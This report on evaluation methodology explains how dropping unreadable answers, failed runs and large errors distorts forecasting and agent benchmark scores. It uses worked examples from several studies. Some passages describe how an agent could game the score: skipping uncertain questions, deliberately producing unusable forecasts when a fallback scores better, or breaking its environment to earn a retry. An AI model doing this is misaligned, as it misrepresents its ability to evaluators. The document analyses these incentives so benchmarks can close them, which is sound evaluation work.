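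### Trimming both ends and removing only the worst

In older forecasting papers, "trimming" usually means something different from applying an error threshold. Armstrong and Collopy describe it as discarding both high and low errors. They also adjust both ends of their own relative errors, lowering values above 10 to 10 and raising values below 0.01 to 0.01. Among the annual forecasts for one year ahead, 1.7% of relative errors were above 10 and 0.4% were below 0.01.

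Removing only the largest errors makes a forecasting system look more accurate than it is, even when nothing is wrong with the data. Trimming both ends instead estimates a typical value. For example, ten errors of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 have a mean of 5.5. Discarding the smallest and the largest leaves the mean at 5.5, but discarding the two largest lowers it to 4.5, although the forecasts are no better.

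A trimmed mean also removes the same share of rows from every system, whereas a fixed threshold removes more rows from a system that fails more often. If researchers discard the five largest and five smallest errors of both A and B, A stays at 2.0 and B scores 3.7, because five of B's errors of 50 remain. If B's ten bad errors grow from 19 to 21, its trimmed mean rises from 2.0 to 2.1, because making a forecast worse can't improve its score under this method.

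Heavy enough trimming can still hide failures. Discarding ten errors from each end would remove all of B's misses of 50 and give it a score of 1.0. That score fairly describes B on an ordinary sample, where it is more accurate than A, but it is a bad estimate of the error someone would accumulate by relying on B every day.

Even light trimming lowers the average when errors are lopsided, and the size of an error usually is, because it can't fall below zero but can be arbitrarily large. Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, show how much this can matter with real data. They studied monthly sales forecasts for 412 household and personal care products from a European manufacturer. Software produced each forecast, and experts at the company then changed 4,779 of them. Davydenko and Fildes wanted to know whether the changes helped:

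| Measure (lower is better) | Software | After the experts' changes |
|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 47.88% | 56.85% |
| MAPE, 2% trimmed | 34.51% | 37.22% |
| Absolute error relative to average sales | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Absolute error relative to average sales, 5% trimmed | 0.33 | 0.31 |

The 2% trim cut the experts' MAPE by about a third. Assuming the trim removed 2% of the rows from each end, the largest 2% of their percentage errors must have averaged about 1,050%. Many of these huge percentages came from months with very low sales, not from especially damaging mistakes. In the last two rows, the experts do slightly worse than the software on the full data but slightly better after the 5% trim.

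Davydenko and Fildes conclude that trimmed averages of such lopsided errors are biased, and that the bias depends on both the trim level and the number of observations. They also concede that choosing the trim level usually remains subjective. They instead calculate the ratio of the experts' MAE to the software's MAE for each product, and average the logarithms of these ratios. On a logarithmic scale, halving the error and doubling it are equally far from no change, so the values spread out much more evenly on both sides. Trimming 5% then changes the average ratio only from 0.90 to 0.89, so on this measure the experts reduced the error by about 10% either way.

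Armstrong and Collopy acknowledge that their study ignores large errors, which are sometimes the main concern, as in forecasts of droughts, floods, hurricanes, power shortages or the cash flow of a financially weak company. They suggest that RMSE might be appropriate in such cases, provided that differences in scale are not a problem.

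## What changes when unreadable answers and failed runs are left out?

If a forecast is left out because its error exceeds a threshold, anyone with the raw log can put it back and recalculate the average. An unreadable answer or a crashed run has no error to put back, and the effect of leaving it out depends on how good the forecast would have been, which nobody knows. Researchers can still check which samples tend to fail, and for some scores they can calculate how much the missing forecasts could change the average.

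### Which forecasts go missing

Failures become more likely as the required output gets longer. *TemporalBench* (2026), which tests agents on time-series tasks, found that their most frequent failure was a forecast with the wrong number of values. In *Fidel-TS* (2025), another time-series benchmark, language models gave usable forecasts less often when the horizon grew from 24 to 168 steps. When forecasting many variables at once, they often ended the sequence early or returned the wrong number of variables.

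Weak models usually fail more often than strong ones, but there are big exceptions. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) used 14 language models to check other models' output and got no label for 9.7% of it, with more missing labels from the smaller models. *AMEL* (2026) tested whether earlier messages in a conversation sway a model's yes-or-no judgments. The two highest rates of unreadable answers came from Qwen3 30B, a fairly small open model (28.4%), and Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model (22.3%).

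The same samples also tend to fail again when rerun. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), language models graded 1,200 responses on seven criteria. One judge failed to give 54 of its 8,400 scores, and 25 of those 54 were for a single criterion. Rerunning the failed items left the same scores missing, but the judges ran with random sampling turned off, so this mainly rules out temporary technical faults. Another judge's missing scores were concentrated in longer prompts.

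### Missing at random and missing not at random

Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing data. Data are "missing completely at random" if every row has the same chance of going missing. This would happen if a server failed for an hour while an agent was working through its samples in random order.

Data are "missing at random" if the chance that a forecast is missing depends only on things the researchers have recorded, such as its horizon. Forecasts with long horizons may fail more often than those with short ones, but among forecasts with the same horizon, those that would have been bad fail just as often as the rest. If they fail more or less often, the data are "missing not at random".

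Suppose an agent makes 100 short forecasts and 100 long ones. If every answer were readable, its mean error would be 2 on the short forecasts, 6 on the long ones and 4 overall. But the parser can read only 90 of the short forecasts and 50 of the long ones.

| | Missing at random | Missing not at random |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error, 90 readable short forecasts | 2 | 2 |
| Mean error, 50 readable long forecasts | 6 | 5 |
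| Reported mean, 140 forecasts | 3.43 | 3.07 |
| Mean after weighting both horizons equally | 4.00 | 3.50 |

In both columns, the reported mean is too low because it includes too few long forecasts. Giving the two horizons equal weight fixes this in the first column. It doesn't fully correct the second, where the agent's readable long forecasts missed by 5 on average and the unreadable ones would have missed by 7. A researcher who has only the readable forecasts can't tell whether the unreadable ones would have missed by 5 or 7 on average.

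Knowing why an answer is missing doesn't always show which kind of gap it is. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) simulates all three kinds in benchmark results, and it gives safety refusals as an example of both completely random and non-random gaps.

### The effect on accuracy

Suppose a system gets 52 of 100 questions right, and 10 of its answers are unreadable. Its accuracy is 52% if the researchers count the unreadable answers as wrong, and 52/90, or 57.8%, if they leave them out. A second system that gives readable answers to all 100 questions and gets 55 right scores 55% either way, so it ranks above the first system only when unreadable answers are counted.

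Counting the ten unreadable answers as wrong gives an accuracy of 52%, which is correct only if the system would have got none of those questions right. Leaving them out gives 57.8%, the same as assuming that it would have got 57.8% of them right. If it had got all ten right, its accuracy would be 62%, so its accuracy on all 100 questions must be between 52% and 62%.

TimeClaw's rule of leaving out unscorable rows also applies to its accuracy tasks. On the 7-day multiple-choice questions, TimeClaw's published accuracy is 0.868 and GPT-5.4's is 0.821. If GPT-5.4 lost no rows and TimeClaw lost more than about 5.4% of its own, counting the lost rows as wrong would put GPT-5.4 ahead. Readers can't rule this out because the paper doesn't report how many rows were left out.

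### Bounds for a Brier score

The same reasoning works for any score with a minimum and a maximum. A Brier score on a yes-or-no question lies between 0 and 1. If B is the reported mean and c is the coverage, then

$$c\,B \;\le\; \text{mean on all samples} \;\le\; c\,B + (1-c)$$

Suppose a model gives readable answers to 430 of 500 questions, with a mean Brier score of 0.18 on those 430. The 430 scores add up to 77.4. If the other 70 forecasts had been perfect, the mean over all 500 would be 77.4/500 = 0.155. If all 70 had been as wrong as possible, it would be (77.4 + 70)/500 = 0.295. The gap between these two means is always 1 − c, where c is the share of questions scored, however good the readable forecasts are. Here it is 0.14, which is large compared with the difference between two models, often 0.01 or 0.02.

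Worst-case calculations can still establish the direction of an effect if it is large enough. In *AMEL*, 5,965 of 84,088 answers were unreadable, and the unreadable share varied with the kind of earlier messages by more than chance would explain. The researchers therefore filled in every missing answer twice, first to favour their result as much as possible and then to undermine it as much as possible. The effect kept its direction both times, but its size changed, so they are confident only about the direction.

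Leaving out missing forecasts also gives forecasters an incentive to skip questions they are unsure about. Wang and colleagues point out that the Brier score is strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the probability it believes. This no longer holds if skipping a question carries no penalty. Suppose a well-calibrated agent would say 0.5 on half the questions and 0.9 on the rest. Its expected scores are 0.25 and 0.09, which average 0.17. If it refuses to answer the first half, its average improves to 0.09, even though it is no better at forecasting.

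### A model that lost almost a quarter of its forecasts

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, asked six models for probabilities on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For the more recent questions, five models have 1,501 or 1,502 readable forecasts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 has only 1,152, with a Brier score of 0.189. Its score on all 1,502 questions could be anywhere from 0.145, if the 350 missing forecasts were all perfect, to 0.378, if they were all as wrong as possible. The other models score between 0.183 and 0.234, so Claude could be the best or the worst of the six.

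However, the published results contain several clues that the 350 missing questions were ordinary ones:

- Sonnet 4.6 has readable forecasts for between 75% and 82% of the questions in every topic with at least 20 questions. Chance alone would produce differences of that size.
- Its coverage is also about 76% on an older set of questions.
- If a forecaster always gave the overall frequency of "yes" as its probability, its Brier score would be 0.217 on the 1,152 questions and 0.216 on all 1,502. The mix of outcomes therefore barely changed.
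- Its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5, answered every question and averaged 0.186. On the questions that both models answered, Sonnet 4.5 scored about 0.004 better than Sonnet 4.6, or roughly 0.185, so it must have averaged about 0.19 on the ones that Sonnet 4.6 lost.

The missing forecasts look close to missing completely at random, even though they make up 23% of the total. Those questions could still have been unusually hard for Sonnet 4.6 in particular. But it would have done worse than the constant forecast overall only if its score on them averaged above about 0.305, which is worse than answering 0.5 every time. The bias from leaving them out is probably small.

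### Bitcoin prices, with the number of valid forecasts

Fakhari and Safayani (2026), in *PRICE*, adapted a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to forecast the next eight hourly Bitcoin prices from the previous 96. They calculate every error measure only on valid outputs, which must contain nothing but numbers and have the required length. This rule is strict enough to exclude answers that a person could read, such as their example "The predicted values are 421.5, 422.1". They report the number of valid outputs next to each result in the experiments that compare different setups, but not in their final comparison with other forecasting models.

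The model predicted eight prices either all at once or one at a time, adding each prediction to its input before making the next. The two methods were compared before and after fine-tuning (further training) on Bitcoin prices.

| Setup | Valid outputs, of 1,441 | MAE | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned, eight prices at once | 1,182 | $2,064 | 7.41 million |
| Not fine-tuned, one price at a time | 1,441 | $1,780 | 9.26 million |
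| Fine-tuned, eight prices at once | 1,440 | $535 | 3.26 million |
| Fine-tuned, one price at a time | 1,441 | $446 | 0.42 million |

The first setup lost 259 forecasts, or 18%. Fakhari and Safayani think asking for several values at once makes malformed and incomplete answers more likely. That fits the other evidence on long outputs. But in another of their experiments, the same prompt, also without fine-tuning, gave 1,441 valid outputs in each of the four number formats they tried, so something other than answer length may have contributed.

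Readers can use the published counts to check whether the missing forecasts could change the comparison between the first two rows. Predicting one price at a time has the lower MAE. That would reverse only if the 259 missing forecasts had an average error below $485, which is very unlikely because the readable forecasts from the same setup missed by $2,064 on average.

The MSE comparison is less certain. Writing eight prices at once looks better, at 7.41 million against 9.26 million, but the order would reverse if the missing forecasts had an MSE above about 17.7 million. That would mean a typical miss of $4,200, compared with $2,700 for the readable forecasts. This could easily happen if the model tended to garble its output on the samples it also found hard to forecast.

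Readable outputs can still have large errors. When the researchers showed the model worked examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning it, all 1,441 outputs were valid, but the MAE was $3,296. When they asked it to reason step by step first, 1,403 were valid and the MAE was $13,559.

### Failed runs in an online-shopping task

A study from outside forecasting shows how leaving out failed runs can affect a probability score. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026) ran Google's Gemma 4 31B as an agent on WebShop, an online-shopping task. At each step, the agent stated how likely it was to succeed. The researchers rescaled these probabilities to match actual success rates more closely and then scored them.

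Forecasts are scored with the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what happened. It is measured in nats, and higher is better. If the agent gives itself a 0.8 chance of success, it scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 if it succeeds and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it fails. The score for a run is a weighted average over its steps.

Of 500 runs, 163 finished, 145 reached the maximum number of steps and 192 ended because the parser could not read the agent's output. Raghu and colleagues dropped the 192 and kept the other 308. They argued that the benchmark sets the step limit, so they could treat the outcomes of runs that reached it as unobserved. But parser failures come from the agent's own malformed output, and they suspected that these happen more often in runs that are going badly. Those runs would then be missing not at random, which their method for unfinished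 runs doesn't allow for.

The average score was −0.816 nats on the finished runs alone and −0.657 nats when runs that hit the step limit were included. Those runs averaged 30 steps, compared with about 10 for the finished runs, which suggests their tasks were harder.

As a check, the researchers put the 192 parser failures back in, treating each run as if an outside limit had stopped it at the point of failure. The average score rose by about 0.04 nats, so the parser failures must have scored about 0.10 nats better on average than the runs they had kept. They scored better because the method counts a stopped run as a failure, and the agent had mostly given these runs a low chance of success, which earns a good score when a run fails.

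Leaving out failed runs can therefore make a system look better or worse, whereas removing errors above a threshold can only make it look better. The 0.04 also depends on the assumption that all 192 runs would have failed. If a better parser had let some of them succeed, the low probabilities would have scored badly. The logarithmic score has no lower limit, so its worst case can't be calculated as it can for the Brier score.

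### Forecasting the training of other models

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happens to unusable forecasts. The researchers show a language model the first 20% of another AI model's training run and ask it to predict the rest. In most of these runs, it predicts the loss, a measure of the trained model's error that normally falls during training. It gives a median and the 10th and 90th percentiles at several later points.

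Their skill score compares each forecast with one that repeats the last observed value. They divide each forecast's error by the error of the repeated value, take the geometric mean of these ratios, and subtract it from 1. A perfect forecaster scores 1, a forecaster that always repeats the last value scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

They checked each answer against two rules. The strict rule requires exactly the output format that the prompt asked for. The lenient rule requires only that software can read the numbers, and it sorts the percentiles if the model wrote them in the wrong order. The main results use the lenient rule and leave out whatever still fails. These are the counts for eight of the models, each of which received 1,200 forecasting requests:

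| Model | Pass strict rule | Pass lenient rule | Then removed as absurd |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,192 | 1,192 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 822 | 1,181 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 982 | 984 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 852 | 1,163 | 19 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 166 | 1,199 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 341 | 610 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 203 | 572 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89 | 242 | 0 |

The choice of rule matters a lot for some models. Almost all the Claude Opus 5 answers that passed only the lenient rule had usable numbers but a missing or malformed explanation. The strict rule would have excluded almost a third of the model's forecasts for this reason, although Claude Opus 5 had the highest skill of any untrained model on loss curves when it saw only the curve. Even under the lenient rule, the smallest models, Qwen3.5-0.8B, 2B and 4B, gave no readable forecast on 49%, 52% and 80% of requests respectively.

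Zhao and colleagues also remove absurd forecasts, by comparing them with the visible part of the curve. They take the lowest and highest values in that part and extend the range by five times its width in each direction. If the loss has varied between 3 and 4, for example, they remove any answer with a median below −2 or above 9. The filter doesn't use the true value, so it can't single out forecasts for being wrong, and unlike with an error threshold, a user can apply it before the outcome is known. It still depends on the system's output, and it would also remove a correct forecast that the loss was about to move far outside its earlier range.

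The filter removed only 40 of 14,278 forecasts. The researchers also calculated scores without it for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the largest change was a drop of 0.007. That is reassuring for those two models, but they lost only 8 forecasts and 1 forecast, respectively. The researchers did not recalculate the score for DeepSeek-V3.2, which lost 19. The scores also use a geometric average, which softens the effect of extreme errors, so a filter like this could change an ordinary MAE far more.

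Unreadable answers affected scores more than absurd ones. In a second check, Zhao and colleagues scored every invalid, missing or absurd answer as if the model had repeated the last observed value. The scores of five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, changed by at most 0.01. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score on the curve-only test fell from 0.60 to 0.48 because it had given valid answers to only 217 of 300 questions. This moved it from slightly ahead of GPT-5.6 Luna (0.57) to behind Qwen3-Next-80B (0.54), which answered all 300.

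The fall in skill is easy to reproduce. A skill of 0.60 means an average error ratio of 0.40. If 72% of the answers have that ratio and the other 28% have a ratio of 1, the geometric mean is 0.40^0.72, or about 0.52, which gives a skill of 0.48.

The same calculation lowers the smallest models' scores more. Qwen3.5-2B has a published skill of 0.31 when given the curve, the settings and a description of the run, but that covers only 59 of 300 questions. If the other 241 were scored as if the model had repeated the last value, its skill would be roughly 0.07.

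### Is a format failure a forecasting failure?

One reasonable argument for leaving these rows out is that a benchmark is supposed to measure forecasting, and a missing bracket doesn't show whether a model understands the weather. Zhao and colleagues make this point about their strict rule, and the Claude Opus 5 results support it. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) screened for benchmarks that rank models by how well they follow an output format instead of by ability. Format problems can also be easy to fix. In the Bitcoin experiment, fine-tuning raised valid outputs from 1,182 to 1,440.

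Even if the agent's reasoning was sound, an unreadable answer gives the user no forecast. A grid operator who needs to know tomorrow's electricity demand by six o'clock can't use it. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a study of how models judge blame and responsibility, leaves invalid answers out of its scores but warns against judging a model by its score alone if it rarely gives a usable answer.

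The argument about format supports parsing answers more leniently rather than leaving them out. If the numbers are somewhere in the text, a lenient parser can find them and the forecast can be scored like any other. Most of the answers it still can't read contain no complete forecast, so claiming that the model would have forecast those samples well is a guess.

Formatting errors are also hard to separate completely from forecasting errors. A model that puts its 10th percentile above its 90th, or returns the wrong number of values, may be getting the forecast wrong as well as the format. DeepSeek-V3.2 put its percentiles in the wrong order in 81 of 287 answers about loss curves. Its forecasts were also poor. In 60 answers its median was far below every value it had been given, and its mean error was 0.759, compared with 0.272 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

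A user who gets no forecast doesn't suffer the worst possible error, because they can try again or use something simpler, such as the last observed value. They then face the substitute's error plus the delay. Forecast-Dojo has a fallback rule for unusable forecasts, and the second check by Zhao and colleagues takes the same approach. Gemini 3.8 Flash has a skill of 0.60 when it answers, but a user who relied on it and repeated the last value whenever it failed would get 0.48.

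## When is leaving a row out justified?

Researchers have to leave out rows on which no forecast could get a meaningful score. The simplest case is the invented weather station whose thermometer failed at noon. Others are cancelled questions, percentage errors on values close to zero, and outages in the evaluator's own equipment.

### Missing and corrupt true values

*AirQualityBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests models that forecast hourly levels of six pollutants at 3,720 monitoring stations around the world. About 40% of the readings are missing. Stations also record impossible values, such as negative concentrations, and codes like −999 that mean "no reading". If the scoring program treated one −999 as the true value and the forecast was 12, the error would be 1,011. Adding that row to a thousand forecasts that each miss by 3 would raise the average error from 3 to about 4.

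Xu and colleagues remove invalid readings and record which readings are valid in a mask, a table of ones and zeros. They calculate errors only on the valid readings and use the same mask for every model. If they had filled the gaps by interpolation, as MTBench does with its temperatures, a model that makes smooth forecasts would score well partly because interpolated values also lie on a smooth line.

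With missing readings masked, the average score mostly reflects places with good monitoring. African stations lack 61% of their readings and European stations 31%, so Africa has 5% of the stations but only about 3% of the valid readings. However, masking doesn't favour any model by removing its worst rows.

### Questions that never got an answer

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, does not score questions that it resolves as "ambiguous" or "annulled". A question is ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, for example because news reports conflict. It is annulled if the facts are clear but the question doesn't fit them, perhaps because it rested on an assumption that proved false. The main argument for this policy is that two careful forecasters can read a badly worded question differently, and scoring it would unfairly punish one of them for a reasonable reading.

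A benchmark can also leave out too few questions, and then it scores forecasts on questions that have no valid outcome. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI agents write 1,499 questions and other agents resolve them months later. The automatic resolver annulled five. A human expert checked a random 100 and found three that needed annulling, of which the resolver had annulled only one. In one case the US government shutdown had halted the data collection, and in the other two the permitted sources did not publish the required data. Two missed annulments in 100 would mean about 30 in the full set, though an estimate based on two cases is very uncertain.

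### Percentage errors near zero

Suppose the true value is 0.01 and the forecast is 1.01. The forecast is off by 1, which is 100 times the true value, so the percentage error is 10,000%. If 99 other forecasts are off by 20% each, the MAPE over all 100 is 119.8%.

Xu and colleagues drop true values below 0.1 before calculating MAPE. Their MAE and RMSE still include those readings, so a model that predicts heavy pollution on a clean day still scores worse on both.

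A limit of 0.1 doesn't solve the problem entirely. If the true value is just above the limit, a miss of 1 is still an error of almost 1,000%. This may explain why the MAPE of one model, ASTGCN, is 1.40 at six hours, 13.43 at twelve and 1.66 at eighteen, while its MAE stays between 12.7 and 13.7, though the 13.43 could also be a typing error. The limit's effect also depends on the units. Xu and colleagues keep each data provider's own units and warn that these may differ for carbon monoxide. A reading of 0.09 parts per million is below the limit, but the same concentration is about 100 in micrograms per cubic metre.

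Some researchers set the limit much higher. Li and Moura (2019), in *Forecaster*, predict hourly taxi demand at 996 places in Manhattan and, following earlier work, exclude hours with fewer than 10 rides from MAPE. Some limit is reasonable, because their model's RMSE is about 5 rides, so a typical miss in an hour with only 5 rides would be a 100% error. However, they chose places that average at least 10 rides an hour, and at the less busy ones many hours probably fall below 10. Their MAPE of 20% covers only hours with at least 10 rides, and only the RMSE includes the quieter ones.

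### An outage on the evaluator's side

In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), agents controlled simulated robots using a separate vision service. When that service went offline, the agent answered that vision was down, and the grader marked the episode as a failure. In their first run, the researchers also counted 30 episodes as failures in which the connection to the language model had broken. They now rerun any episode with either fault, and for vision faults they do so whatever the outcome was.

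Rerunning every episode affected by an outage, including the successes, avoids inflating the success rate. Suppose an agent normally succeeds half the time, and an outage affects 20 episodes, but the agent still completes 5 of them. Rerunning all 20 should give about 10 successes, or 50%. Keeping the 5 successes and rerunning only the 15 failures would give 12.5 successes on average, or 63%.

### Three questions to ask about an exclusion rule

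These grounds have enough in common to suggest a test:

- Would the rule remove the same rows for every system?
- Did the researchers fix it before they saw the errors?
- Does it serve the quantity that the benchmark is supposed to measure?

| Reason for exclusion | Same rows for every system? | Fixed before the errors were known? | Serves the measured quantity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or corrupt true value | Yes | Yes, if researchers clean the data first | Yes |
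| Annulled question | Yes | The criteria can be, but people apply them later | Yes |
| True value near zero | Yes | Yes, if the limit is set in advance | Yes, if another measure keeps the row |
| Outage on the evaluator's side | No | Yes, if a logged fault triggers it | Yes, but a rerun is usually better |
| Error above a threshold | No | The limit can be | Not if the score is meant to be the average error |
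| Output the parser can't read | No | The format rule can be | Not if the user needs a forecast every time |

A rule can remove the same rows for everybody and still distort the result. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), a benchmark of forecasts about simulated worlds, cites a finding that forecasters can improve their scores by exaggerating the chance of an extreme event if the score covers only the times when one happened. If floods happen on 10% of days, an honest forecast of 0.1 has a Brier score of 0.81 on flood days, where lower is better, while a forecaster who always says 0.9 gets 0.01. Over all days, the honest forecaster scores 0.09 and the other scores 0.73. Researchers could apply the flood-only rule to every system and announce it years ahead, but it still wouldn't measure forecasting skill. *ForecastBench-Sim* avoids this problem by selecting questions about rare events before the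 simulation draws any specific outcome.

It matters when a row is removed, because a single question can decide a close ranking. Ma and colleagues found a flawed question about a race in Monaco in their set of 300. A report of the race was dated within the period agents could search. They kept the question because removing items after looking at the models' answers would change the set being scored. Claude Opus 4.6 leads Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 0.30 on a 100-point scale, or about 1.6 of the 528 points available. Deleting one two-point question that Opus always got right and Sonnet always got wrong would put Sonnet ahead. The lead is well within the margin of error, but someone who had seen the answers could still change which model ranks first by choosing what to delete. Ma and colleagues discuss flawed questions individually and would treat any reduced set as a separate analysis.

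Annulments are open to the same abuse, since somebody has to decide on them after the forecasts are submitted. It would be safer if that person couldn't see which system would gain.

Whether leaving out a row is justified can depend on how the researchers describe the score. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, create 30 questions a day from Polymarket and drop those on which the market has already converged by the forecasting deadline. The rule removes the same questions for every system and doesn't use the outcome. It is reasonable for a test of forecasting uncertain events. But the score is a weaker guide to how an agent would do on everyday questions, because an agent that would give a probability of 0.5 to something almost certain isn't penalized for it.

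An error threshold is harder to justify by this test. Researchers can fix the limit in advance, as Liu and colleagues may have done if TimeClaw's thresholds are official. It would still remove different rows from different systems, and it can let a system with ten disastrous forecasts beat one with none. The remaining average describes the typical size of the errors that stay below the limit, not the system's average error. A paper could report it under a separate name, alongside the share of rows above the limit.

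It is less clear whether leaving out parser failures is justified. A format rule announced in advance gives fair notice, and a benchmark could legitimately measure accuracy only when a system answers. But TimeClaw's tasks require a forecast for every sample, so a score that leaves out the unreadable ones doesn't measure performance on the full task.

### When a rerun is fairer

An outage affects only the systems running at the time, so excluding the affected rows leaves systems with different samples, while rerunning them avoids this. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents speed up software, has 768 scored runs from eight agents, with three runs on each of 32 tasks. Another 215 runs ended because the connection to the model kept failing, and the researchers continued or reran them. But they counted timeouts and running out of memory as the agent's failures.

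They also had 65 more eligible runs than they needed, and used the three most recent for each agent and task. They selected runs only by finish time and validity, not by score. Choosing the best three would have raised the scores of any agent with extra runs.

Reruns are harder in live forecasting because the outcome may become known before the rerun. Chai and colleagues excluded forecasts that agents finished after the submission deadline of ForecastBench, a live benchmark, because those agents could have searched for the outcome. This left three systems without a ForecastBench score. That possibility of searching justified the exclusion, even though the exclusion depended on when the systems finished.

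Researchers can prepare for reruns by saving the evidence. Bosse and colleagues had an agent do the web research, then gave the saved research to each forecasting model. This let them test Gemini 3 Pro, which came out later, without giving it newer search results. Most of the research took place on October 21–23, 2025, but they retried failed queries on October 27, so a few questions may have had several more days of news.

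TimeClaw's runs on MTBench don't have this difficulty, because the benchmark's financial news ends in 2023. If a service outage ended a run, Liu and colleagues could repeat it with the same inputs.

### Working out who was at fault

Provider errors can be mistaken for a model's own failures. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), where language models manage a simulated supply chain, 22 of DeepSeek's 288 calls and 8 of Luna's failed in the first round. The software treated each failure as an order for zero goods and logged it as a rule violation. Luna's calls failed because they hit the researchers' account limit of 20 requests per minute. Those failures stopped once the researchers kept to the limit, so the evaluator was at fault and a rerun was fair.

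DeepSeek still had seven failures in the second round. Each time, the model used its whole allowance of 12,000 output tokens (the units in which models write text) on hidden reasoning and produced no visible answer. The prompts were short and ordinary, and the researchers doubt that a larger allowance would help. These failures should count against DeepSeek because leaving them out would hide a real weakness. Counting every failed call, however, would have penalized Luna for a badly configured test.

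Timeouts need similar checks. The evaluator is probably at fault if several systems stalled in the same few minutes, or if the sample finishes normally on a lightly loaded server. The agent is probably at fault if the log shows it repeating searches until its time ran out. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026), which tests agents on changing business rules, first checks for infrastructure faults, including a provider that stalls for more than 90 seconds, and considers the agent's own failures only after ruling those out.

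*InfraBench* (2026), which has agents repair and operate computer networks, retries any run that fails before the agent starts work and scores all other runs, including those that crash. If later crashes were also retried, an agent could get another attempt by breaking its own environment. A run gets zero if the damage is so bad that the grading program can't run.

An attempt that times out can still pass. In *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), an analysis of the Terminal-Bench benchmark, graders score whatever the agent left behind when time ran out, and 11.8% of those attempts pass. The time limit also affects the comparison between agents, because the weakest ones fail mostly by running out of time. Timeouts are a fair part of the score if the limit matches a user's real deadline, but with an arbitrary limit the score may mostly reflect speed. The same analysis leaves out other infrastructure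 failures, which make up roughly 27% of the original trials, so it would help to know whether they were spread evenly across agents.

TimeClaw's exclusion of runs that "terminate abnormally" could cover faults outside the system or within it. If the outside language-model service went down, a rerun would be fair. If one of TimeClaw's own forecasting tools ran out of memory, that would be a failure of the system under test, since a user would be relying on the same tools.

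Refusals usually count against the system, because the user asked for a forecast and didn't get one. Researchers should check whether the model still refuses when the question is worded more neutrally. If it answers, the original wording may have triggered the refusal, and they should give every model the new wording. They should also check whether the model declined or the provider blocked the request before the model saw it. A block still counts if the benchmark tests the product that people use, but it is weak evidence about the model's forecasting ability. *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of agents that use tools, separates runs lost to infrastructure failures from refusals, so that an outage isn't counted as a cautious decision not to act.

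When a parser may be rejecting sound answers, somebody should read a sample of the rejected replies without seeing the true values. A reader who knew them might pick the better of two numbers in a confused reply. If a rejected reply contains one clear forecast, the parser is at fault, and the remedy is to correct it and rescore the saved replies from every system. Rerunning the model would be worse, because it would replace the original forecast with a new one that might be more accurate by chance. Zhao and colleagues' lenient rule recovered forecasts this way, from replies the models had already given.

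## What can be scored in place of an unusable forecast?

Researchers can give a row a substitute score instead of leaving it out. An unreadable answer can receive the score of a standard forecast or a fixed penalty. An extreme error already has a value, so researchers can cap it or report a median, which extreme values barely affect. They can also keep the average over usable forecasts and publish the failure rate beside it. All of these rules can be exploited, some much more easily than others.

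### Fallback forecasts

A fallback forecast is a fixed forecast that researchers score whenever the system produces no usable one. For a series of numbers, it can be the last observed value, as in the check by Zhao and colleagues. For a yes-or-no question, it is usually 50%.

Take the earlier example of a model with a mean Brier score of 0.18 on 430 of 500 questions. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, so the mean over all 500 becomes (430 × 0.18 + 70 × 0.25) / 500 = 0.190. Other substitutes give other results:

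| Score given to each of the 70 missing forecasts | Mean over 500 questions |
|---|---|
| 0.10 (a very good fallback) | 0.169 |
| 0.18 (same result as leaving them out) | 0.180 |
| 0.25 (a forecast of 50%) | 0.190 |
| 1 (the worst possible score) | 0.295 |

The result describes what a user would get by using the model when it produces a forecast and the fallback when it doesn't. It doesn't show how much of the score comes from the fallback, and in the first row the failure makes the model look better.

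The quality of the fallback also determines whether an agent can improve its score by skipping a question. If an agent assigns an event its true probability p, its expected Brier score is p(1 − p), which is never more than 0.25. A fallback of 50% always scores 0.25, so it gives a well-calibrated agent no reason to skip, even when the agent has no information about the question. The same is true of a fallback that assigns equal probabilities to K outcomes. With the Brier score summed over all outcomes, a calibrated agent's expected score is 1 − Σp², which is at most 1 − 1/K, the score for equal probabilities.

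An overconfident agent can still gain by failing to give a usable forecast. If it answers 0.9 on questions that turn out "yes" half the time, its Brier score averages 0.41, which is worse than the score it would get for failing.

### Equal probabilities in Forecast-Dojo

In Forecast-Dojo, Ye and colleagues replace each unusable report with equal probabilities on the K outcomes offered. They split the credit among outcomes tied for the highest probability, so each replacement has an accuracy of 1/K. Its log loss, which is the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, is log K, or 0.69 for two outcomes and 1.39 for four.

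Answering every question this way would give a Brier score of 0.771. Without research tools, four of the 12 models did worse: Kimi K2.5 (0.773), DeepSeek-V3.2 (0.805), Nemotron 3 Super (0.882) and gpt-oss-120b (0.896). Nemotron's output was unusable 9% of the time, and those failures improved its score. If it had failed on every question, its Brier score would have been 0.11 better.

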